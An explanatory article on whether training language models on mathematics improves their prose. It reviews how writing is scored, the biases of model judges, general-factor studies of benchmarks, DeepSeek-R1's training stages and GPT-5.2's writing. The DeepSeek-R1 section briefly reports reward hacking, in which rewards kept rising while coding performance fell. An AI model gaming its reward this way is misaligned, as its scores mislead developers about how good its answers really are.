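# Why training an AI model on one skill can improve unrelated ones such as writing, and what is unexplained

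## What transfer between abilities means and how writing is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text a small piece at a time. Developers train it first on an enormous collection of writing, then on narrower tasks such as mathematics, programming or conversation. Training on one task often changes how well the model does on others, and researchers call this change transfer. Transfer is positive if the other ability improves and negative if it worsens. Forgetting is the loss of an existing ability during later training.

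Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers, and includes no essays in this training. The model may then write better essays than it did before, or worse ones, and researchers disagree about which to expect. They have studied transfer from mathematics to other kinds of reasoning, such as logic puzzles and science questions, much more than transfer to prose. Results about reasoning are, by themselves, weak evidence about prose.

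### How a model is trained

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses by far the most text and produces a base model. The model predicts the next piece of a passage, then is adjusted to make the piece that actually came next more likely, and this repeats across the whole collection of text. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, point out that such collections run from novice forum posts to expert prose, so a base model tends to match the quality of the text it continues.

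In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, some written by people and many by stronger models. It still learns by predicting the next piece of text, but from a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of learning from examples. The answers are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training is on-policy when the answers come from the current model rather than from other writers.

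The effect of training depends heavily on where the score comes from. *Language Models That Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) describes the two usual sources. The first is a verifiable reward, which a program can calculate. In mathematics, the program compares the model's answer with the known correct one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In code, it runs tests. No program can check an essay like this, so developers collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer people preferred. Either way, training raises the average score over many requests. The weakness of a reward model is that it depends on the judgment of the people whose preferences it was trained on. If they were not expert readers, as Li and colleagues note, that limits how well the reward model can judge writing.

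Models trained with verifiable rewards usually write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The basic version of the method rewards only the final answer, so the trace can take whatever form makes correct answers more likely. A model can also write a trace before an essay, which is one reason to think training on mathematics could affect its prose.

The difference in scoring is also a common explanation for why models improve faster at some skills than others. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, an article on remarks by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, attributes the large gains in code and mathematics to automatic checking and contrasts them with writing, which has no clean metric to train against. If training on mathematics did improve prose, developers would gain, with little extra effort, an ability they find hard to train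 for directly.

### Three claims that sound alike

"Mathematics makes models better writers" can mean several things, and the evidence for one version often gets used to support another.

The weakest version of the claim is that newer models are better at both the trained skill and writing. Test scores from many models can establish this correlation but can't explain it, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, data and every stage of training. DeepSeek-R1 is famous for its training on mathematics, but its writing scores are also only correlational evidence, because its developers trained it on writing too.

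A second version of the hypothesis is that mathematical text in pretraining improves prose. Testing this requires pretraining at least two models from scratch, matched in size and total amount of text, with mathematics in one and other text in its place in the other. The choice of replacement text matters. If the mathematics replaces novels, the loss of the novels may hide any benefit. If the mathematics is added without removing anything, the model also trains on more text, which could itself explain an improvement.

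Transfer in the strict sense is the claim that further training on mathematics alone improves prose. To test it, a researcher copies a model, trains one of the two versions only on mathematics, and compares their prose under identical conditions. This comparison can still mislead if the training was supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, because those solutions are written in explanatory English and the trained model may have picked up some of the stronger model's style along with the mathematics. It can also mislead if the starting point is a base model, which has had no training in answering requests, because almost any training that teaches it to answer and then stop could raise its essay scores. The best comparison therefore includes a third version that had the same amount of training on a different subject.

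### How researchers score prose

All of these experiments need a number for the quality of a piece of writing, and there are several ways to get one.

The cheapest way to measure writing is with a model judge, a language model that grades another model's writing, often against a rubric (a list of criteria). Creative Writing v3 is a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of tasks) that works this way. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, each model responds to 32 prompts three times. The judge scores the pieces on a rubric and also compares them in pairs. The pairwise results determine an Elo rating, the system chess uses to rank players by whom they beat. Bhaskar and colleagues used this benchmark in their training experiments at Princeton. The benchmark cuts off long outputs before comparing them, so that a piece can't win on length alone, but it doesn't correct for a judge's bias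 toward its own writing.

Another measure comes from votes on Chatbot Arena, where a visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. These votes reflect presentation as well as content, and LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, introduced a second ranking that controls for answer length and the number of headers, bold phrases and list items. Surge AI, which promotes a rival leaderboard, objects that voters often spend only a few seconds on a comparison, which favours a strong first impression over coherence or restraint. This objection seems fair for long stories, but less so for short emails.

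Blind reading by professionals is slower and more expensive. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 trained writers and three language models to write passages of 200 to 450 words in the manner of well-known authors. Nearly all the writers came from graduate creative-writing programmes. The same writers then compared human and machine passages in pairs, without knowing which was which and without judging their own work. These experts chose the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, while a separate group of 131 lay readers chose it in 44.0%. The experts also agreed with one another far more than the lay readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts reached 0.41 to 0.67 on writing quality, and the lay readers 0.07 to 0.22. Lay readers tended to praise flow and ease of reading, while experts wrote about narrative voice, syntax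 and passages that explained too much.

The models in that test date from 2024, so the 82.7% figure doesn't show how current models would perform. Even for the 2024 models, the result changed with further training. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of individual authors, the experts preferred the model's version in 62% of pairs. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports the same split between experts and 516 general readers, but its 28 experts are probably the same people as in the earlier test.

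Finally, a program can measure reading difficulty from features such as the length of words and sentences. These measures take little computation and always give the same result for the same text. They also capture qualities that some readers value. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that one cluster of readers, mostly lay people, gave most weight to readability, sentence complexity and variety of vocabulary. But a dull paragraph can be easy to read. Researchers sometimes use these measures alongside judgments of quality. For example, *What is Good?* (2026) attaches readability statistics to 30 texts in six tiers of quality, then tests how a model's scores change when the texts get worse.

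### How far model judges can be trusted

Most evidence on transfer to prose comes from model judges, because few research groups can pay professional writers to read thousands of samples. So it matters how often the judges agree with careful human readers.

On average, model judges agree with people about creative writing only slightly more often than chance. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested this on 1,800 pairs of texts, in English and Chinese, with obvious errors and large differences in length removed. The texts in each pair still differed in creativity, style or emotional effect, and trained annotators clearly preferred one. Fourteen model judges matched that preference 53.9% of the time on average. Reward models of the most common type matched it 52.7% of the time, but they reach about 95% on a standard benchmark where the worse answer is unsafe, false or off-task, so they had apparently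 learned to spot mistakes. One reward model that writes out its reasoning before scoring reached 81.8% on the English pairs, which shows that a model can do much better than chance.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a partly newer set of judges on 526 creative-writing comparisons and found about 58% agreement. The texts came from the same collection, so this is more an update than an independent confirmation. Giving the judges a rubric left agreement on creative writing flat or slightly lower for seven of the eight. When the researchers swapped the order of the two texts, GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 46% of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62% and Kimi-K2.6 on 11%. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), which pooled five datasets of writing preferences into an earlier benchmark, also found that leading models performed close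 to chance.

In *RAVEL* (2026), however, a model judge agreed 88% to 92% of the time with 36 annotators who had writing backgrounds. The judge had a rubric and a high-quality reference text, and the reference made the largest difference. This is encouraging for tasks with a good reference, but open-ended stories often lack one, and Chen and colleagues had no suitable references for their creative-writing pairs.

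Model judges also tend to favour machine-written text. Li and colleagues removed one section from published research papers, had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write a replacement, and asked the same two models which version was better. The models picked the machine's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. The verdict also depended on the rubric. With machine-generated rubrics, the machine's version won every time. These rubrics were checklists of the paper's content, so they rewarded a section for cramming in the whole paper and penalised the human author for leaving things out. After the researchers revised the rubrics to favour expert prose, the result reversed, including on a few papers they had not used in the revision. They assumed throughout that the published section was better, and no blind readers confirmed this.

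*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares a model judge's scores with human ratings of 100 stories from a Reddit forum and 100 by five recent models. Readers rated the two sets about equally creative. The judge, a single open model, gave every machine-written story the maximum score for creativity. Such a judge is useless for detecting transfer, because a model's stories would get full marks both before and after training. Its scores for the human-written stories varied, but they followed readers' ratings only weakly. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

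Using several model judges doesn't necessarily reduce bias. *HoWToBench* (2026) found that five model judges' scores correlated highly with one another, and interpreted this as a sign of shared biases.

AI judges can also favor answers for their formatting. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five AI judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain paragraphs and the other with headings, bullets and bold type. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

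Judges' preferences on length are less consistent. When Soumik padded answers to almost three times their length, Llama 3.3 and both Gemini models favoured the padded version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter one. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a length bias of 12.9% in human evaluators and 17.3% in model judges, although its material was spoken dialogue. These biases are a practical problem for research on transfer, because training on mathematics could easily change how long a model's answers are or how often it breaks them into steps, and a judge may score that change as better writing.

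### The parts of writing

"Writing" covers several abilities, and there is no reason to expect transfer to improve them all equally. A writer has to plan a piece, follow the brief, get the facts right and make each sentence clear. Style and originality are separate abilities.

Some of these writing skills resemble mathematics more than others. Planning an argument, like solving a math problem, requires keeping track of constraints and putting steps in an order that works. Whether a text follows its brief and gets its facts right can also be partly checked. It is much harder to see how rewarding correct answers would teach a model rhythm, or when to leave something out. This is only a guess about where transfer might appear, but it shows why a single score for "writing" can mislead.

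Existing tests weight these parts very differently. *HoWToBench* scores logic, plot, the emotional depth of characters and fidelity to the instructions separately, and checks formatting with a simple program. *Beyond Correctness* tries to remove correctness and keep only creativity, style and emotional effect. Even a separate score may not measure the quality it is named after. In the ratings that Tutone and colleagues collected, human scores for creativity correlated with novelty, originality and surprise, while the model judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with elaboration, meaning how much detail a story contained.

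At the other end, a story benchmark requires models to work ten assigned elements into a short story, which a panel of model judges grades from 0 to 10. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* page, which records the scores up to August 2025, labels the benchmark "Flawed". A model that got better at including all ten elements could score higher even if its sentences stayed as flat as before.

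## One general ability, or many skills trained together?

Models that score well on mathematics tests usually score well on other tests too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly 15 benchmarks rank the same models. It used a correlation that equals 1 when two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

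Epoch AI researcher Greg Burnham describes two possible explanations for why models' scores on different tasks rise together in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In his "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, and anything that raises this ability improves them all. In his "contingent" world, the skills are separate, and developers have to improve each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all the skills.

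Training a model on mathematics would improve its prose if both skills draw on one general ability, but not if they improve together only because developers train both. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case, so scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. It helps to know how developers trained particular models and when each skill improved.

### The general factor

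Principal component analysis, the usual tool for studying patterns like this, is easiest to picture with two benchmarks. Each model is a point on a graph, with its mathematics score on the horizontal axis and its coding score on the vertical axis. If the scores rise together, the points form a long, thin cloud, and a line along the length of the cloud captures most of the differences between models. A model's position on that line is a weighted sum of its two scores, called the first principal component.

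The method works the same way with forty benchmarks. It finds the weights that account for as much of the variance (the total spread in the scores) as possible, then a second set that accounts for as much of the remainder as possible, and so on. When the first component dominates and every benchmark has a positive weight in it, researchers call it a general factor. The idea goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

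In late 2025, Burnham applied this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores models on a single scale. According to Epoch AI, the index now combines 41 benchmarks. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several of them, and a model scores higher by doing better on the harder ones. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

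In Burnham's analysis, the first component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The positive weights are less informative than they sound, because they follow mathematically whenever every pair of benchmarks is positively correlated. The component's size is more informative, since unrelated benchmarks would have spread the variance over many small components. Burnham also had to estimate many missing scores, each from the five most similar models, which may have made the models look somewhat more uniform than they are.

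Twelve benchmarks account for 80% of the total weight, and they hardly test prose. The largest weights are on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions, 0.30), a code-editing test (0.29) and a mock mathematics competition (0.28). The others include trick questions, games, computer-aided design and harder mathematics. One of them, LiveBench, has some language puzzles, but these have fixed answers. None of the twelve uses a reader or a model judge to rate how well a passage is written. So the general factor is good evidence that mathematics, coding and science scores are correlated, but almost no evidence about writing.

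### Other studies of the same pattern

Researchers looked for a general factor in language models well before Epoch did, and they didn't always find one. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) analysed 29 models and found three related factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which reviews this work, gives correlations of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning and 0.43 between comprehension and language modelling. Comprehension was also strongly correlated with model size (0.70).

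Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models and did find a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance on 12 benchmarks. They also found a smaller factor that combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing. "Writing" here comes from a classification of human abilities and covers understanding text as well as producing it, so it shouldn't be taken as a measure of good prose. Ilić and Gignac considered whether the general factor reflected intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned, and leaned towards achievement, which would fit the contingent world quite well.

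Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied the pattern to scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to the amount of computation used in training. Fitting a scaling law normally requires training models of different sizes, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead used public models and reduced their benchmark scores to a few components. They found that, within a family of models, these components rose with the logarithm of computation, so each tenfold increase in computation added about the same amount. Families differed in how much ability they gained from the same computation.

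Scores on different skills may rise together simply because larger training runs improve many skills at once. A larger pretraining run usually contains more mathematics and more prose, so a model could improve at both without either skill helping the other.

Newer studies mostly agree that there is a large general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. The general factor in human test scores typically explains 40% to 60%. These percentages depend heavily on the choice of models and tests, so the differences between studies don't mean much.

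The mix of models matters especially because most of these datasets span several years. A model from 2019 is worse at nearly everything than a model from 2025, so almost any two benchmarks will rank them the same way. Epoch AI warns that this inflates some of its own correlations. Krakauer tried to reduce the problem by analysing each period separately on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models released after September 2024, when developers had begun to train models to produce long reasoning traces. Developers starting to specialise could explain the drop, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish this.

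Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) compiled the broadest dataset, from Microsoft Research, in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. It covers public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with about 23% of the possible scores available. Two numbers per model were enough to predict most of the rest. When they hid half of a model's known scores and estimated them from the other half, the median error was 4.6 points.

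The first of these numbers is a general factor, and all 133 benchmarks count positively towards it. They include the Chatbot Arena ratings, which are the closest any of these analyses comes to measuring prose, though not very close, since visitors ask for help with code and facts as well as writing. The second number reflects subject matter, with long documents and coding at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention earlier work that relates it to how much a model had trained on the kind of task in question.

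They also report that two components explain more than 90% of the variance in smaller tables with no missing scores. This is weaker support than it seems because the table with the most benchmarks, 13, has only six models. Six models can differ from each other in at most five independent ways, so two components were bound to explain a lot of the variance.

All of these studies compare finished models, so their correlations can't show what more training on mathematics would do to the other scores. Researchers also disagree about whether a statistical dimension like this corresponds to anything inside a model.

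### The case for broad transfer

The strongest arguments for one general ability propose a reason why skills should transfer. Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, made one such argument in *Why reasoning models will generalize*, published in Interconnects in early 2025. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. Writing out a reasoning trace lets it spread a hard problem over many pieces and keep intermediate results in the text for later steps to use. Lambert argues that this suits the way language models process information in general, so better reasoning should help well beyond mathematics and code. Training may also teach a model to use more computation on harder problems, which would help with almost any task.

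Lambert predicted that reasoning models would become superhuman in areas where a program can check the answer, and would also beat older models in many areas where it can't. As early evidence, Lambert cited OpenAI's safety research and DeepSeek-R1, which had just topped a leaderboard for creative writing and humour.

In the safety research, OpenAI trained its models to reason about written safety policies, with a language model checking how well they applied the policies. The models then handled unfamiliar safety situations well. This shows that training a model to reason can work for a subject as unlike mathematics as safety, but not that training on mathematics would have produced the same improvement. A similar method might work for essays, but it would require training the model on essays.

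Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a different argument, based on the variety of the training tasks. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared today's reinforcement learning with early pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of literary text, mostly fan fiction as he remembered it, and improvements on that text didn't carry over well to other kinds. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and generalised much better. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, it could roughly continue the pattern, though nobody had trained it to.

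Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going the same way. Developers started with mathematics competitions, then added code, and are now adding many other tasks. In Amodei's view, the aim is to train on enough kinds of tasks that the model also improves at tasks it wasn't trained on. Amodei says Anthropic already sees substantial transfer from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but gave no measurements.

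Patel objected that companies are building training environments to teach models to use Excel, Slack or a web browser, which would be odd if the models could pick up these skills on their own. Amodei replied that developers don't need to cover every skill, just as pretraining doesn't need to include every possible sentence. Both could be right, since a developer might collect hundreds of tasks to get broad transfer and still find that training on each task mostly improves the model at that task.

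Amodei's argument counts against the idea that mathematics alone improves prose. If transfer depends on variety, a model trained only on mathematics has too little of it, as GPT-1 did when trained on fan fiction. Amodei was also less certain about writing than about code. Asked how soon AI would match human experts, he said some doubt remained about tasks such as writing a novel, planning a mission to Mars and making a fundamental scientific discovery.

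### How scores can rise together without transfer

A general factor can appear just because separate skills are trained together, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company releases four models, with training budgets that grow from 20 units to 80. It always spends half on mathematics and half on prose, and training in one has no effect on the other. The mathematics score is 20 plus the amount spent on mathematics. The prose score is 30 plus half the amount spent on prose.

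| Budget | Spent on each skill | Mathematics score | Prose score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 35 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 30 | 50 | 45 |
| 80 | 40 | 60 | 50 |

The correlation between the two scores is exactly 1, and principal component analysis would find one component, with positive weights, that explains 100% of the variance. Someone who saw only the scores could easily conclude, wrongly, that mathematics and prose depend on the same ability. If the company had spent its whole final budget on mathematics, the resulting model would have scored 100 in mathematics and 30 in prose, the same prose score as a model with no prose training.

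If a second company has the same four budgets but spends three quarters of each on mathematics, its last model scores 80 in mathematics and 40 in prose. Across all eight models, the correlation between the two scores falls to 0.42. There is still a general factor, with positive weights on both tests, and it accounts for 71% of the variance when the tests are put on a common scale. The remaining 29% belongs to a component that contrasts mathematics with prose, with all the second company's models on the mathematics side and all the first company's on the prose side.

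Burnham found something similar in real scores. The second component in Epoch's data gave positive weights to benchmarks where a model carries out long tasks on a computer, and negative weights to visual tasks and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Burnham couldn't tell what the component represented until a colleague recognised the pattern as typical of Claude, Anthropic's model, so Burnham named it "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 last.

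Burnham thinks Anthropic concentrated on models that can write software with little supervision, and that without a similar investment in advanced mathematics its models didn't become exceptional at it. This favours the contingent world, but the evidence is modest, as Burnham says, because the component was only borderline significant when compared with random data. It is also compatible with a good deal of transfer, since Claude could owe much of its mathematical ability to training on other things and still be worse at mathematics than a competitor trained on it directly.

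Burnham gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to buy if one general ability improved everything. This spending isn't conclusive evidence either, since Amodei explains it as a way to get variety.

One possible test is to find a task that no developer has trained for and see whether performance on it follows the general factor. But outsiders don't know what developers train for. Prose would be a poor choice of task because nearly every developer trains its models on some writing.

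### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

Developers rarely publish enough to show which stage of training improved which skill. The Chinese company DeepSeek did for R1, the model that Lambert pointed to as a sign of broad transfer. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives scores for each stage of training. R1 is famous for reasoning, but it was also trained on writing, so its success in creative writing may not be a side effect of its reasoning training.

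DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The tasks came from mathematics, code and logic, and the reward depended only on whether answers were correct and followed a required format. R1-Zero became very good at mathematics, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same reasoning trace. The company then went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages. It calls the intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

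The table gives each version's scores on three benchmarks. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition. AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard consist of open-ended requests, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers against those of another model. These two tests reward helpful, well-presented answers to many kinds of requests, so they measure more than prose quality. The last row shows DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, which comes from the same base model.

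| Version | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | Base model, fine-tuned on thousands of readable reasoning examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Dev1, with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Base model, fine-tuned on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, including writing | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
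| R1 | Dev3, with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and, near the end, on general requests scored by reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary chat training | 39.2 | 70.0 | 85.5 |

R1-Zero has the lowest open-ended scores in the table, although its score on the AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 during training. The DeepSeek team attributes the model's limited writing ability to the narrow focus of that training. But the paper doesn't give the base model's open-ended scores, so it's unclear whether R1-Zero improved on them.

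Dev1 shows how much presentation matters on these tests. Its training examples were R1-Zero's solutions to reasoning problems, which people and DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten in a more natural, conversational style. They included no essays or stories, yet Dev1 scored twice as high as R1-Zero on AlpacaEval. Its mathematics score was 19 points lower, so better mathematics can't explain the gain. Dev1 had learned to give readable answers, whereas R1-Zero tended to end its reasoning with only the result.

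The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is the most useful one for judging transfer. Dev1 already answered readably, and DeepSeek then gave it reinforcement learning on checkable tasks only, plus a small reward for keeping to one language. Its mathematics score rose by 15 points and its AlpacaEval score by 5.7, while its ArenaHard score fell by 3.8. DeepSeek concluded that this kind of training greatly improves reasoning but has limited influence on the benchmarks that reflect user preferences.

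DeepSeek first added writing data when it trained Dev3. It used Dev2 to generate correct solutions to reasoning problems, combined them with about 200,000 other examples covering creative writing, role-play, translation and factual questions, and fine-tuned the base model again on the whole collection. One published example is a comic poem about tentacles, with a reasoning trace that covers the rhyme scheme and how to set up the final line. The open-ended scores rose only a little at this stage, by 6.3 and 2.4 points.

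The final stage brought much larger gains, 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard, while AIME rose by less than two. DeepSeek included general requests, including creative writing, only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, when it also rewarded the answers that its reward models preferred. It kept this part short because longer training against those reward models led to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to get high scores without giving better answers. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

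The final scores probably overstate how much the answers improved. To train the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 choose between pairs of answers, using the same judging instructions as ArenaHard. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 to score well with a judge very similar to the one that later graded it.

Transfer may still explain part of these results. R1 finished 17.6 points above DeepSeek-V3 on AlpacaEval and 6.8 points above it on ArenaHard, and its long reasoning training may have helped it gain more from the final stage. Testing this would require giving the same final stage to a model without the reasoning training, and the paper includes no such comparison. The paper does show that R1 was trained on creative writing in two separate stages before anyone ranked it as a creative writer, so its place on that leaderboard is weak evidence that training on mathematics improves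 prose.

### Prose in GPT-5.2

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 shows the opposite pattern, with strong technical skills and disappointing prose. At a developer event in January 2026, a questioner told Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, that users found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025 and promoted partly for its writing. Altman agreed. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. He explained that OpenAI has limited bandwidth and "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another."

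Altman's remarks fit the view that a model has many skills trained together, rather than one general ability. If one ability were behind everything, the work on reasoning and code should have improved the model's prose too, or at least kept it from falling behind an older model's. Altman also said that even models meant for coding should write well, and promised that later versions would write better than GPT-4.5. This suggests that he sees good prose as something OpenAI has to work on separately from code.

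Altman's account is only a short remark about a complicated product, and it describes neglect. A neglected skill may fail to improve, whereas negative transfer would mean that the technical training made the prose worse. The comparison with GPT-4.5 can't show which happened, because the two models differ in other ways too. The complaints also weren't only about style. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, quotes a reviewer who noticed a "flatter tone" but also found that GPT-5.2 contradicted itself when reading contracts and other long documents.

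### Whether the best models at mathematics are also the best writers

The same model recently led in both mathematics and general popularity. *AI Benchmark Update* (2026), a digest of public leaderboards from mid-June, ranked Claude Fable 5 first on both FrontierMath, with 87.8%, and Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), with a rating of 1510. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 models came next on both lists. The digest is a second-hand source, and developers have since released newer models.

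The two lists don't match closely below first place. GPT-5.5 scored 72.5% on FrontierMath, about 15 points behind Claude Fable 5, but its Arena rating was only 4 points lower (at a slightly lower reasoning setting). A 4-point difference in rating means that visitors would prefer Claude Fable 5 in about 50.6% of direct comparisons, which is nearly a tie. Claude Opus 4.7 was one point further back on Arena, although it wasn't in the top four on FrontierMath. So among the leading models, a large advantage in mathematics came with hardly any advantage in votes. The votes also cover every kind of request, and a ranking based only on essays and stories could look different.

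## The view that training shifts a model towards ways of working it already has

One explanation for transfer is that reinforcement learning on mathematics teaches a model very little that is new. During pretraining, a model is trained on much text in which people plan, check their work, abandon bad ideas and split tasks into parts, and it learns to do these things sometimes itself. Training on mathematics makes it do them more often, because they lead to correct answers. The same habits are useful elsewhere, so the model gets better at other tasks too. On this view, a model trained on mathematics might write a better essay because it now tends to outline the essay first, which it could already do before that training.

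The way reinforcement learning works makes this view plausible. In a common version, the model answers the same problem several times. Each answer's value is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the whole of a correct answer more likely, including any planning or checking in it. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A habit therefore has to appear in a successful answer before training can strengthen it.

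### Habits that predict improvement

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked why the same training helps some models much more than others. They trained two small models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models were initially poor at it. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

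The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning traces: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Even before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. Qwen's scores rose as checking and backtracking became more common.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the habits caused the improvement by first fine-tuning Llama on a small set of examples that displayed them, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama then matched or beat Qwen after the same reinforcement learning. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked just as well. Examples padded to the same length with placeholder text didn't work, so the benefit didn't come from longer answers alone. They also gave two versions of Llama extra pretraining on mathematical web pages, one on pages rich in the four habits and the other on pages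 with few of them. Only the first version went on to improve as much as Qwen.

This is strong evidence, at least for small models on one puzzle, that reinforcement learning builds on habits a model already has. But it doesn't strengthen all of them. When Llama started with all four habits, training increased checking and backtracking and reduced the other two. One of these was setting subgoals, which is probably the most useful of the four for planning an essay. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful habits to depend on the task, and they list creative writing among the areas where those habits are still unknown.

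### Whether training adds abilities or brings them out

If training only makes existing habits more frequent, a trained model shouldn't be able to solve any problem that the original model could never solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem, because a model that can solve a problem only once in 200 attempts will usually fail it on an ordinary test.

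The table shows what happened to one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 821 competition problems that the researchers had kept out of its training.

| Stage of training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was far more reliable but could solve slightly fewer problems in total. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in several families of models and in code as well as mathematics. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, a base model solved 23 with repeated attempts and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Lucky guesses could have inflated the base model's results, so the researchers took an easier set of problems and read its solutions to the 25 hardest ones it had solved.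 For 24 of them, at least one solution was properly reasoned.

They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raised the success rate however many attempts the model was given, apparently by teaching it new ways of reasoning.

If this holds for prose, mathematics training can't teach a model to write a kind of essay it couldn't write before, but it might make the model write its better essays more often. That would still matter a lot, since most people read only the first answer.

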